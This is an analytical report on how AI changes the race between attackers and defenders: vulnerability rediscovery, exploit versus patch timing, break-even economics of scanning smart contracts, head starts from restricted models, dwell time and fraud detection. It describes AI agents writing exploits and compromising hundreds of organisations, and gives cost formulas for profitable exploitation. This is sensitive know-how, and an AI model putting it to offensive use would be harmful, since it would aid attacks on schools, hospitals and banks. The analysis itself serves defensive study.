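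A confirmed finding may also be less useful than it sounds. Of 34 published reports to curl from the new scanning service, the project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted 6 as minor ones and not yet judged 9, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The reviewing firms' 94% success rate includes real bugs that a maintainer won't fix, for instance because an attacker could never reach them.

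Two of Garrity's other points are weaker. Garrity treats about 1,700 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. Garrity also counts only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, using a ledger of individual findings. The dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629, but the number of candidates rose by 11,813.

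Whether the finder owns the code seems to make a large difference to whether a flaw gets fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk, including reports from an automated tool that predates language models. Programmes that sent a few carefully chosen reports got 58% to 94% of them fixed. Three vendors that scanned their own products shipped many times more fixes than before. The programmes differ in their targets and in the quality of their reports, so the way a flaw reaches the people who can fix it can't explain all of the difference, but a company that finds a flaw in its own product can assign someone to fix it.

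### Whether the supply runs out

A defender who fixes a flaw gains only if an attacker would otherwise have found it and used it. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla used this point to question the value of searching for flaws, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* If a program contains so many flaws that years of searching hardly reduce their number, an attacker can always find another, and the one the defender fixed was probably not the one the attacker would have found. The search also costs money, and publishing a fix shows attackers where to look on machines that haven't installed it.

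Rescorla found no clear evidence that flaws in mature software were running out. A 2006 study did find a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system that its developers had audited heavily for years. The question remains open. Public records of new flaws, known as CVE records, rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Among flaws in code that Lbath and colleagues could date, serious ones at least ten years old were found 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most records don't list any tool.

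Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion in this. But a much better tool would raise the count at first whether the supply of flaws was large or small, so this isn't evidence of an endless supply either. Vendors could test whether the supply is running out now by repeatedly scanning the same code in their own products with the same model and budget, fixing every flaw found each time, and checking whether the number of new finds falls.

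### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Even if the supply of flaws never ran out, fixing them would still help if attackers tended to find the same ones as defenders. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and other software, and found that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept secret to exploit them, while Herr and colleagues studied bugs that people had reported to vendors, often in products that many people were searching.

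If 5.7% of flaws are rediscovered each year, somebody else would have found about 6 of every 100 flaws a defender fixes within a year, and about 25 within five years if the rate stays constant. At 20%, the figures are 20 and 67. These are high estimates of the number attackers would have found, because the second finder may be another defender.

There are signs that AI has considerably raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing developer of Linux, the operating system behind most web servers, wrote in a comment reproduced by Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) in April that the Linux security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier. By 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and every day different people reported the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In May, greg k-h (2026), a senior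 Linux developer, approved guidance telling people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", as Tom's Hardware reported.

The closest thing to a figure for duplicate discoveries comes from Douglas Bagnall, a developer of Samba, a program for sharing files between computers. He wrote that maybe a third of valid security bugs are now reported more than once (Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). This is one person's impression of one project. Another contributor to the same discussion had reported a dozen or so bugs to a major project without hearing that any was a duplicate.

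Duplicates can become more common for two reasons, and the reports from maintainers don't separate them. AI searchers may be more alike than human experts are, which makes any two of them more likely to find the same flaw. Or there may just be more searchers, which would produce more duplicates even if they were no more alike than before. If each searcher independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one rival finds it is 5% with one rival and 64% with 20.

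*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested directly how alike AI searchers are. It gave ten cheap models files containing flaws that AI systems had already found, and counted a success only if a model identified the same flaw. Together, the models found most of the flaws again, though no single run did. When they could read some of the surrounding code, every model found 21 of the flaws, and no model found 11 others. Splitting a fixed number of attempts among different models found more flaws than giving them all to one model, because the flaws that each model missed only partly overlapped. So AI searchers are similar, but not similar enough for one defender's scan to cover everything that attackers' scans would find.

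Attackers and defenders may be less likely to find the same flaws when the flaws are harder to find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six flaws linked to Anthropic's restricted model and tested whether three other models could find them when pointed to the right files. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, an open model, found none. Six flaws are too few to estimate a rate, and the models might have found more with more attempts. The result is consistent with the idea that a better model finds some flaws that nobody else will find for a while, and Rescorla's doubt applies most strongly to those flaws.

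A high rediscovery rate helps defenders only if they fix flaws quickly. When the rate is high, each fix probably removes a flaw that an attacker has found or soon will, but a flaw that has been reported and not yet fixed is probably known to others too. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks. Attackers began trying to exploit it before the agreed date for making it public.

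So far, however, attackers don't seem more likely to use flaws found by AI than other flaws. Garrity identified 1,061 AI-found flaws from the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, in line with the rate for all flaws (CyberScoop, 2026). Of the 442 CVEs that Garrity credits to Anthropic, attackers had used 2 by November.

### New code

Programmers keep adding flaws, so finding and fixing old ones is only half the account. Suppose they add 1,000 a year to some body of software and defenders fix 20% of the existing flaws each year. The stock settles at 5,000, because at that size the fixes exactly match the additions. In general

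stock = flaws added per year ÷ fraction fixed per year

If AI tools let defenders fix 40% a year, the stock falls to 2,500. If AI also doubles the amount of code that programmers produce, and the new code is as faulty as the old, the stock returns to 5,000. The numerator and denominator of the fraction have both doubled, so users are no safer than before, even though attackers haven't improved. Failed fixes also lower the fraction. In one earlier study, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw.

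The best-tested way to add fewer flaws doesn't involve AI: it is to use programming languages that make it impossible, or at least much harder, to write past the end of reserved memory as the image program did. Google moved new Android code to such languages, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and judged the evidence strong only for this one.

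AI can also check code before release, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview this way. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, describes a future in which such checks are a routine part of building software. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws these checks keep out of finished products, so the numerator of the fraction is unknown.

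### When a search pays for itself

Attackers and defenders with the same agent may still not search equally hard, because they don't earn the same from what they find. Their earnings are unusually easy to compare for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. A smart contract holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules, so a flaw in one can be valued at the amount a thief could take.

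In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) built an agent that writes exploits for smart contracts, and calculated when scanning contracts for flaws is profitable. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, an attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000, while a defender breaks even only at $60,000.

Simple arithmetic shows what those figures involve. Let c be the cost of scanning one contract, p the chance that the scan yields a working exploit, and g the share of the money that the searcher gets to keep. Scanning pays when the value at stake is at least

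V = c / (p × g)

If p is 0.1%, an attacker who keeps everything and breaks even at $6,000 must be spending $6 per contract, because it takes 1,000 scans to find one contract worth $6,000. A defender with the same agent has the same c and p, so a tenfold difference in the break-even value has to come from g. That fits a defender who is an outside researcher paid a bounty of 10% of the money at risk, a common rate for smart contracts.

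| Searcher | Share of the value kept | Break-even at $6 per scan | Break-even at $1.22 per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who keeps everything | 100% | $6,000 | $1,220 |
| Thief who loses half to rivals and launderers | 50% | $12,000 | $2,440 |
| Outside researcher on a 10% bounty | 10% | $60,000 | $12,200 |
| Owner checking the contract that holds its own money | 100% | $6,000 | $1,220 |

A contract's owner gains as much from finding a flaw as a thief does, because fixing it saves all the money the thief could take. The gap that Gervais and Zhou report is therefore between thieves and bounty hunters. It would close if bounties rose to match the money at risk, or if owners scanned their own contracts before putting money in them. Scanning beforehand matters because many contracts are hard to change once they are running.

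The lower scanning cost in the table comes from a later Anthropic experiment, which a reader quoted under Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025). Cheaper scans lower every break-even value by the same factor, so a researcher's stays ten times a thief's. At $6 a scan, only thieves find it worth scanning contracts that hold between $6,000 and $60,000. At $1.22, that range falls to between $1,220 and $12,200. Contracts holding $12,200 to $60,000 then become worth scanning for researchers too, while those holding $1,220 to $6,000, which neither group used to find worth scanning, become worth robbing.

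Better agents also raise p. When Anthropic ran successive models against contracts that thieves had robbed, the simulated amount stolen doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. In the formula, a higher p helps thieves and researchers equally, but in practice the researchers' benefit depends on someone writing a patch.

Flaws in ordinary software are harder to value. A flaw in an email program doesn't give access to a known sum of money, so the thief's return depends on whom they can rob through it. Volunteers who maintain the program may earn nothing for fixing the flaw, which would put g close to zero for the defenders.

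### The defenders' head start

Early-access programmes aim to give defenders a capable model some months before attackers can have an equally good one, so that defenders can find and fix flaws that attackers cannot yet detect. The head start ends when a comparable model becomes available to anyone, particularly if it is *open-weight*, meaning that people can download it and run it on their own machines. A company can refuse to help attackers who use its service, but it cannot stop them from using a copy on their own computers.

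Estimates of the delay for open-weight models differ according to what they compare:

| Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reaching partners, and the release of the open-weight GLM 5.3 | 4 months |
| GLM 5.3 against the best US models, by a US government testing centre | about 4 months |
| Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | about 8 months (range 5.4 to 10) |
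| First unaided flaw-finding in real software that mostly held up | about 10 months |
| The same at expert reliability | about 14 months |

Lbath and colleagues point out that the figures based on real software are upper limits, because they depend on when somebody documented a use rather than when it became possible. The model comparison is more worrying. On a test built from web browser flaws, GLM 5.3, from China's Z.ai, produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. By August, GLM 5.3 was already available for anyone to download.

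A reasonable estimate of defenders' head start from a new restricted model is therefore four to eight months, with the lower end better supported for exploiting browsers. The head start from Mythos Preview has ended. A partner that received the model in April and could fix each flaw within a month had until about July to find flaws it could fix in time. Open-source maintainers were in a much worse position, and most of their head start had gone on checking and queuing. Around the start of September, some weeks after GLM 5.3 came out, Anthropic had counted 421 patched findings out of more than 26,000 candidates.

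Each new restricted model finds flaws that its predecessors missed, so defenders who lose one head start can gain another. If laboratories always gave defenders the new model first and the head start stayed at four months, defenders would always have four months to deal with newly findable flaws. But cheap models can already find many of the flaws that AI has discovered, and a head start doesn't help with those.

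Whether the lead in capability itself shrinks over time depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares top models, whose developers spend exponentially more on training each year, with models built on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The paper proves that on any measure with a ceiling, the gap eventually vanishes because the cheaper model also approaches the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, the lead can last forever. It disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which itself grows very slowly.

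A model can find at most 100% of the flaws in a fixed body of code, so the leading models should lose their advantage over cheap ones on that measure, and each successive head start in finding ordinary flaws should be worth less. The length and complexity of the attacks a model can carry out have no obvious limit, so on that measure an attacker with a large budget might keep an advantage over a defender with a small one, or a well-funded defender over a petty criminal.

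### Four measures of the gap

Four quantities describe how the two sides stand in the search for flaws, and each needs data that organisations could collect:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery rate | Of the flaws a defender finds, the share that an independent searcher also finds within a stated time | Dated finds from both searchers, and a strict rule for deciding that two reports describe the same flaw |
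| Share of AI-findable flaws already fixed | Fixed flaws divided by all the flaws that a stated model could find in the code with a stated budget | Scan results, an estimate of what the scans missed, and a record of working patches |
| Break-even value | c / (p × g), separately for attackers and defenders | Cost per scan including failed runs, the success rate, and the share of the value that each side keeps |
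| Length of the head start | Time from defenders' access to a restricted model until a public or open-weight model equals it | Access dates, and results for both models on the same tests with the same budget |

The share of flaws already fixed is the figure most sensitive to how one counts. Anthropic's 629 patches are 12% of the flaws it has reported and under 2% of the candidate flaws its models have produced. Neither percentage is the share of findable flaws that have been fixed, because some candidates are wrong and the scans will have missed some real flaws.

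Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting how many tagged fish turn up in the next, and the same method can estimate the number of flaws in software. If two independent scans find 300 and 200 flaws, with 60 in common, the code contains about 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000 flaws that such scans can find. Together the scans have found 440 different flaws, and if the maintainers have fixed 250 of them, they have fixed about 25% of the estimated total. Two copies of the same model would find too many of the same flaws, making the total look too small and the share fixed look too large, so it is better to use models from different developers.

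The most important rediscovery rate is the one between defenders and attackers, but attackers don't publish what they find. A substitute is to check how many of the zero-days used in real attacks were already on some defender's unpublished list. Anthropic's ledger makes this possible for Anthropic's own findings. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the full description, and releases the description later. Anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the description hasn't changed. A zero-day attack on a flaw whose fingerprint was already public would count as a rediscovery. The ledger held 7,349 entries by early November. Other laboratories could keep similar lists.

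## The time between an exploit and a patch

Finding a flaw in software protects nobody until a patch reaches the machines that run it. The software's maker usually releases a patch and publishes a description of the flaw at about the same time, and every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch. Meanwhile, attackers turn the description into a working exploit, try it on a few victims and then use it on everyone they can reach.

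*Time to exploit* is the time from a flaw's disclosure or the release of its patch to the flaw's first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. *Time to patch* is how long organisations take to install the patch, which some studies measure from the flaw's disclosure and others from the day a scan detects the flaw on a machine.

### Which steps AI shortens

Attackers can compare software before and after a published patch to see which lines changed, and so learn where to look for the flaw. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's researchers think criminals may find it easier to have AI analyse patches, announcements and published attack code than to look for new zero-days.

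*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) relays an account of an attack at the end of August 2026 by GreyNoise, a company that monitors mass attacks on the internet. One person set a few hundred AI agents on a print-management program that schools and offices use. The agents built a test copy, wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting from nothing. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so restricting access to the best models would not have prevented the attack.

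AI can help defenders draft a patch, list the machines that need it and rank patches by urgency. But an organisation still has to test each patch on its own systems, get approval and schedule downtime. A hospital, for example, can't restart its records system whenever a patch comes out. Attackers have no customers to keep online, and if an exploit crashes one target, they can try another.

| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
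|---|---|---|
| The maker writes a patch | Drafting and checking the fix | Review by maintainers, agreeing on a release date |
| Organisations install it | Finding affected machines, ranking patches | Testing, approval, waiting for permitted downtime |
| Attackers write an exploit | Comparing versions, writing and testing code | Little, if they can get a copy of the software |
| Attackers use it widely | Listing targets, adapting to each one | Exploring victims' networks, collecting money |

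Analysts at the credit-rating firm Moody's wrote in October that computing costs and restricted access to the best models were holding back large AI-run campaigns, but they expected this to be temporary, as Poireault reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). The security company Rapid7 saw signs of AI use in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to Townsend's *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (2026). The true share may be higher, because investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI.

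### How long each side takes

Google's researchers put the average time to exploit at 63 days in 2018 and 5 days in 2023. The series in xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) gives 44 days for 2020, 32 for 2021–22 and −1 for 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates −7 days for 2025.

Patching can still keep attackers out when the average time from patch to exploit is negative. Suppose attackers use ten flaws, six of them 20 days before the patch and four of them 12 days after it. The average is about −7 days, but companies had 12 days to patch the other four flaws before attackers used them. Averages for recent years may also rise later, because attackers who take two years to exploit a 2025 flaw haven't done it yet.

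It is more useful to count zero-days, which are attacked before a patch exists, separately from flaws attacked after a patch. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives Google's monthly averages. Attackers used 10.5 new flaws a month in 2025, of which 8 were zero-days. In the first eight months of 2026 they used 18 a month, of which 11 were zero-days. The zero-day share fell from about 76% to 61%, although August alone had 22 zero-days. Flaws attacked after a patch rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, so most of the growth was in attacks that faster patching could have stopped.

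Attackers who wait for a patch exploit the flaw soon after its release. In February 2026, one group was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. In Rapid7's third-quarter figures, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

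Much of the data on patching relies on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 50% more listed flaws to patch. Exploits also became the most common way into a victim's systems, at 31% of breaches. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the release of the models that found thousands of flaws in 2026.

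Other studies give quite different times to patch, mainly because they start and stop the clock at different points:

| Source of the data | What it measures | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Qualys, a company that scans for flaws | From detecting a listed flaw to closing it | 9 days |
| Verizon | Full resolution of a listed flaw | 43 days |
| Moody's, flaws that attackers have used | From disclosure to patch | 87 days |
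| Moody's, all other flaws | From disclosure to patch | 107 days |

Even the shortest of these is longer than the three days that, by Rapid7's average, attackers need for a severe flaw.

The US list is also incomplete. Attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR, a free program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records, within 24 hours of their publication on 8 November 2026. Baines (2026) found in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the US list still contained none of them almost four weeks later. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several such lists, records when a list first included each flaw, not when attacks on it began, so its entries can't give the time to exploit.

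Even for a single flaw, the time to exploit can depend on the starting point. Details of the PHP flaws of October 2026 leaked early, and Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the patch came out and four days before the official disclosure. The time to exploit was therefore minus 12 hours counted from the patch and minus four days counted from the disclosure.

### What matched speed does to harm

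Suppose it takes P days on average for a machine to get its patch and E days on average for attackers to produce a working exploit, both counted from disclosure. Suppose also that both times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of the event happening tomorrow is the same however long everyone has already waited. Then the chance that the exploit comes first is

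P / (P + E)

If the exploit does come first, the machine waits another P days on average for its patch, because under this assumption the wait so far hasn't brought the patch any closer. The expected exposure, meaning the number of days when an exploit exists and the machine has no patch, is therefore

P² / (P + E)

An exposed machine suffers no damage until somebody attacks it. If attackers with a working exploit take A days on average to attack a particular machine, the chance that they attack it before it is patched is P/(P + E) × P/(P + A).

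| Average time to patch | Average time to exploit | Chance the exploit comes first | Expected exposure | Chance of attack if A is 60 days | Chance of attack if A is 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 60 days | 50% | 30 days | 25% | 49% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% | 15 days | 17% | 48% |
| 30 days | 6 days | 83% | 25 days | 28% | 81% |

When attackers halve the time they take to exploit a vulnerability and defenders halve the time they take to patch it, the exploit still comes first in half of cases, but the expected exposure drops from 30 days to 15. Matched improvement can therefore reduce harm even if defenders gain no advantage relative to attackers.

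The bottom row is harder to judge. Attackers have become ten times as fast and defenders only twice as fast, so the exploit now comes first 83% of the time. Yet expected exposure has fallen from 30 days to 25, because the patch follows sooner when the exploit does come first. The last two columns show that the outcome depends on how quickly attackers reach each machine. If they take about two months, the company in the bottom row is only slightly worse off than at the start. If they take a day, its chance of being attacked has risen from 49% to 81%, and a matched speed-up barely helps. The print-server campaign was much closer to the one-day case.

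In reality the two times aren't independent, because attackers often start work when the patch comes out, and administrators hurry when they hear of an attack. The formulas still show why a figure for the time to exploit has to come with one for how fast attacks spread.

### Machines that never get the patch

Subtracting the median time to exploit from the median time to patch gives a misleading measure of the defenders' deficit when some machines never get the patch. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 machines and attackers produce an exploit on day 20. The first company patches all its machines by day 19, with a median of 10 days. The second has a median of 5 days but never patches 90 of its machines. The second company looks safer by the median, but attackers can get into 90 of its machines and none of the first company's.

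Forgotten machines are common. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion patching records, covering four years, that Qualys supplied to Verizon. Each record covers one listed flaw on one machine, and about 9% of these instances have no near-term prospect of a patch. If the exploit exists from the first day, that 9% alone adds an average of 33 days of exposure per machine over a year (0.09 × 365), more than the 30 days in the top row of the table.

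The median closure time in these records stayed at 9 days in 2025, but the share of instances still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. The 28 days start when CISA adds a flaw to its list, and attackers are already using it by then. Verizon's own figures give a median of 43 days, but if organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, there is no day by which they had fixed half, so that median probably covers only the flaws they finished fixing.

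In Abbasi's figures, defenders got better at patching over four years but also had more unpatched vulnerabilities. The number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The number still open after 28 days grew about sixfold, from 31 million to 184 million, although their share of the total fell from 45% to 35%. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, which would make the trend look worse than it is.

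The medians are also misleading in the opposite direction, because the time to exploit covers only flaws that attackers use. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws published in 2026 by mid-November, according to Josh Bressers of VulnCheck in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). For the other 98.6%, slow patching has so far led to no known attacks.

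A better measure is the share of machines still unpatched on the first day of attacks, together with how many days each then stays unpatched. Calculating it requires a full record of patching over time and the date of the first attack on the same flaw.

### Are defenders losing or forcing attackers to hurry?

*Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) suggests that the fall in time to exploit from 63 days to 5 may be a sign of defenders' success. If companies patch quickly, an exploit soon loses its value, so attackers have to use it at once. Healey and Jain cite the security-testing company Cobalt, which found that the median time to resolve serious flaws had dropped from 112 days in 2017 to 37. They don't conclude that defenders have won, and they argue that pressure drives out the weakest criminals and leaves fewer but more dangerous ones, which produces a Red Queen effect.

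Better attack tools and quicker patching would both shorten the average time to exploit, so distinguishing them takes more detailed data. Web browsers mostly update themselves, whereas somebody usually has to update a router or an industrial controller by hand. If attackers are hurrying because of quick patching, time to exploit should have fallen most for products that are patched quickly. If they simply have better tools, it should have fallen just as much for products that are patched slowly. The number of victims per exploit should also fall if attackers are hurrying to beat patches, and rise if they are just faster. Both tests need times to exploit and times to patch for the same products, but the published figures come from different companies that track different flaws.

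The figures since Healey and Jain wrote allow a rough check of their explanation that pressure from defenders sets attackers' pace. Patching in Qualys's records got faster every year until 2024, which fits. Patching slowed in 2025, so attackers should have been able to slow down too. Instead, the average time to exploit fell again, and in 2026 the number of flaws attacked after their patch nearly tripled.

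One defence of Healey and Jain's view is that quick patching pushes attackers towards zero-days, which would also lower the average time to exploit. By Google's counts, zero-days rose from about 62% of exploited flaws in 2020 to 70% in 2023 and roughly 76% in 2025. In 2026 the share dropped to 61%, which suggests that attackers again find patched flaws worth attacking. Healey and Jain's explanation is plausible up to about 2024, but it doesn't fit what has happened since.

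### Inside the network

Defenders face a similar race after a break-in. *Dwell time* is how long an intruder stays in a network before being detected. If dwell time averages D days, the intruder needs S days on average to reach their target, and both times are exponentially distributed, then the probability that the intruder reaches the target before being detected is D/(D + S).

Mandiant's median dwell time fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to 11 in 2024, then rose to 14 in 2025. The overall drop is large, but it matters only relative to the intruder's speed. Suppose intruders needed 30 days in 2011 and need one day now. They would have finished before being detected 93% of the time with a dwell time of 400 days, and would do so just as often with one of 14 days.

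The median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 even as defenders got better at noticing intruders. Organisations discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43%. Kutscher thinks the longer stays probably reflect intruders' growing skill at avoiding detection, but the mix of cases also affects the median. It was 122 days in espionage cases and those where North Koreans had got themselves hired as IT workers. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they finish, because they lock up a victim's files and demand payment. A faster gang therefore shortens the dwell time without any improvement in defence. Healey and Jain report that the long-term fall in dwell time remains after allowing for this.

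Mandiant's clearest evidence that intruders are getting faster is the time between a first break-in and the handover to another group, which often specialises in ransomware. The median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Faster handovers have mostly hurt the best defenders and make little difference to a typical victim. The median dwell time is 14 days, so if detection times are exponentially distributed, a typical company has less than a 2% chance of noticing an intruder within 8 hours. A company with a median detection time of 4 hours would once have caught about three quarters of intruders before the handover, and now it would catch almost none.

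Installing a patch also doesn't remove an attacker who has already used the flaw to get in. When attackers were exploiting zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler network equipment in September 2026, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal advised customers to look for intruders before patching, because patching alone might not remove them.

### What speed costs

Several large organisations had technical failures within a week in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November. Two days later a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Payments at JPMorgan Chase were delayed on 16 November, and on 17 November Apple's services and a classified network at the National Security Agency failed. The US government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, according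 to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

The evidence that hurried patching caused these failures is strong in only one case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had left some NSA systems unable to restart. The NSA had mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix but didn't say what the fix was for. It had begun installing the fix over the summer, so this was hardly an emergency patch. The cybersecurity experts who told Reuters that rapid patching was probably a major factor were describing a general pressure to patch quickly, and at least one runs a company that sells security tools.

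Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

As a rough calculation, suppose a bank receives 1,000 patches and one in 200 would break something if installed untested. Rushing them all would cause about five outages. At the 2026 rate, attackers will use about 14 of the 1,000 flaws. If the bank could pick out the 100 most dangerous flaws, and these included 10 of the 14, it could rush those patches, causing half an outage on average, and test the rest properly. Attackers could then use the other four flaws while the bank tested the remaining patches.

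In 2025, Qualys's customers patched 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them as exploited, 30% more than the year before. The total number of instances grew faster, so the share patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi argues that only automated patching can close the gap, and Qualys sells such a service. Automation would remove the wait for approval, but a faulty patch would also reach every machine sooner. Installing patches on a few machines first would limit the damage but delay protection for the rest. Attackers using the PHP flaws broke into Amazon's decoy servers within three days of their first attempts, so a bank that spent a week on testing would have been too late.

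## Fraud detection against offenders who adapt

Unlike a software maker, which can remove a flaw, a bank can't stop criminals from phoning its customers or buying stolen card numbers, so its main defence is to examine each payment as it happens and refuse the suspicious ones. Banks usually do this with a machine-learning model trained on earlier payments. Criminals soon notice which payments fail.

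Fraud statistics distinguish between unauthorised and authorised fraud. In *unauthorised* fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment, for example with a stolen card number. In *authorised* fraud, which most people would call a scam, a criminal deceives account holders into sending the money themselves.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a gang has bought 10,000 stolen card numbers and starts to use them.

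1. The bank's model gives each payment a score, based on such things as the amount, the shop, the device and the account's history.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or asks the customer to confirm it. Otherwise the payment goes through.
3. Weeks later, customers notice charges they don't recognise and complain, and the bank labels those payments as fraud.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the new labels and put it into service.
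5. Meanwhile the gang tries small variations in amount, shop and device, and keeps the ones that work.

Offenders learn within seconds whether a payment went through, but a bank's fraud labels take 120 to 180 days to mature, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). The paper simulates how well a bank can judge its own fraud model during that wait. In the simulation, the score for the quality of the available evidence fell to about 0.5 within 30 days even when fraud didn't change, mainly because the evidence was getting old. When offenders changed their methods so that the same features no longer indicated the same risk, the score fell to 0.24 by day 60. The exact figures depend on the simulation's settings.

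Slow labels give offenders a lead. Suppose complaints about a new method take 60 days to arrive, and another 20 days pass before a retrained model is running. The method works for 80 days. If the gang then needs 20 days to find another one, it has a working method 80% of the time:

share of time with a working method = lead / (lead + search time)

If AI halved both the gang's lead and its search time, the gang would still have a working method 80% of the time, which is the Red Queen effect again. But complaints would go on taking 60 days, because AI doesn't make customers read their bank statements any sooner. If AI halves only retraining and searching, from 20 days each to 10, the lead is 70 days and the gang has a working method 88% of the time. A gang that looks for its next method while the current one still works would do even better.

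Banks can get some labels faster by having investigators check suspicious payments. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, so they return a small set of labels and the rest arrive later. Investigators also see only what the model has flagged, so if a new fraud method gets a low score, nobody looks at it until a customer complains.

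### Payments with no known outcome

When a bank blocks a fraudulent payment, there is no victim to report it. Suppose a bank blocks 10,000 payments and 2,000 customers call to say that theirs were genuine. The other 8,000 were a mixture of attempts by thieves and by genuine customers who then paid with another card. The bank can't tell how many there were of each, and if it counts all 8,000 as fraud, it overstates the money it has saved.

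Missing outcomes can also damage the next model. Suppose 300 of 1,000 payments from newly registered phones are fraudulent, and the model blocks 280 of the fraudulent payments and 100 genuine ones. Only 20 of the 620 payments that go through are fraudulent, or about 3%, although the true rate is 30%. If engineers retrain the model only on the payments that went through, whose outcomes are known, it will treat new phones as nearly safe, and the gang can go back to using them.

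One remedy is to let through a small random sample of the payments that the model would block. If the bank allows 100 of 10,000 such payments and 70 turn out to be fraudulent, about 70% of the 10,000 were fraudulent, give or take 9 percentage points. Refunding the 70 frauds at £150 each costs about £10,500. A large bank can afford this, but it will have allowed some thefts it could have stopped.

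### The adversarial classification game

Most methods for updating models treat changes in the data as independent of what the model does. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) instead treated detection as a game in which the data changes in response to the detector. They tested this approach on spam but also had fraud in mind.

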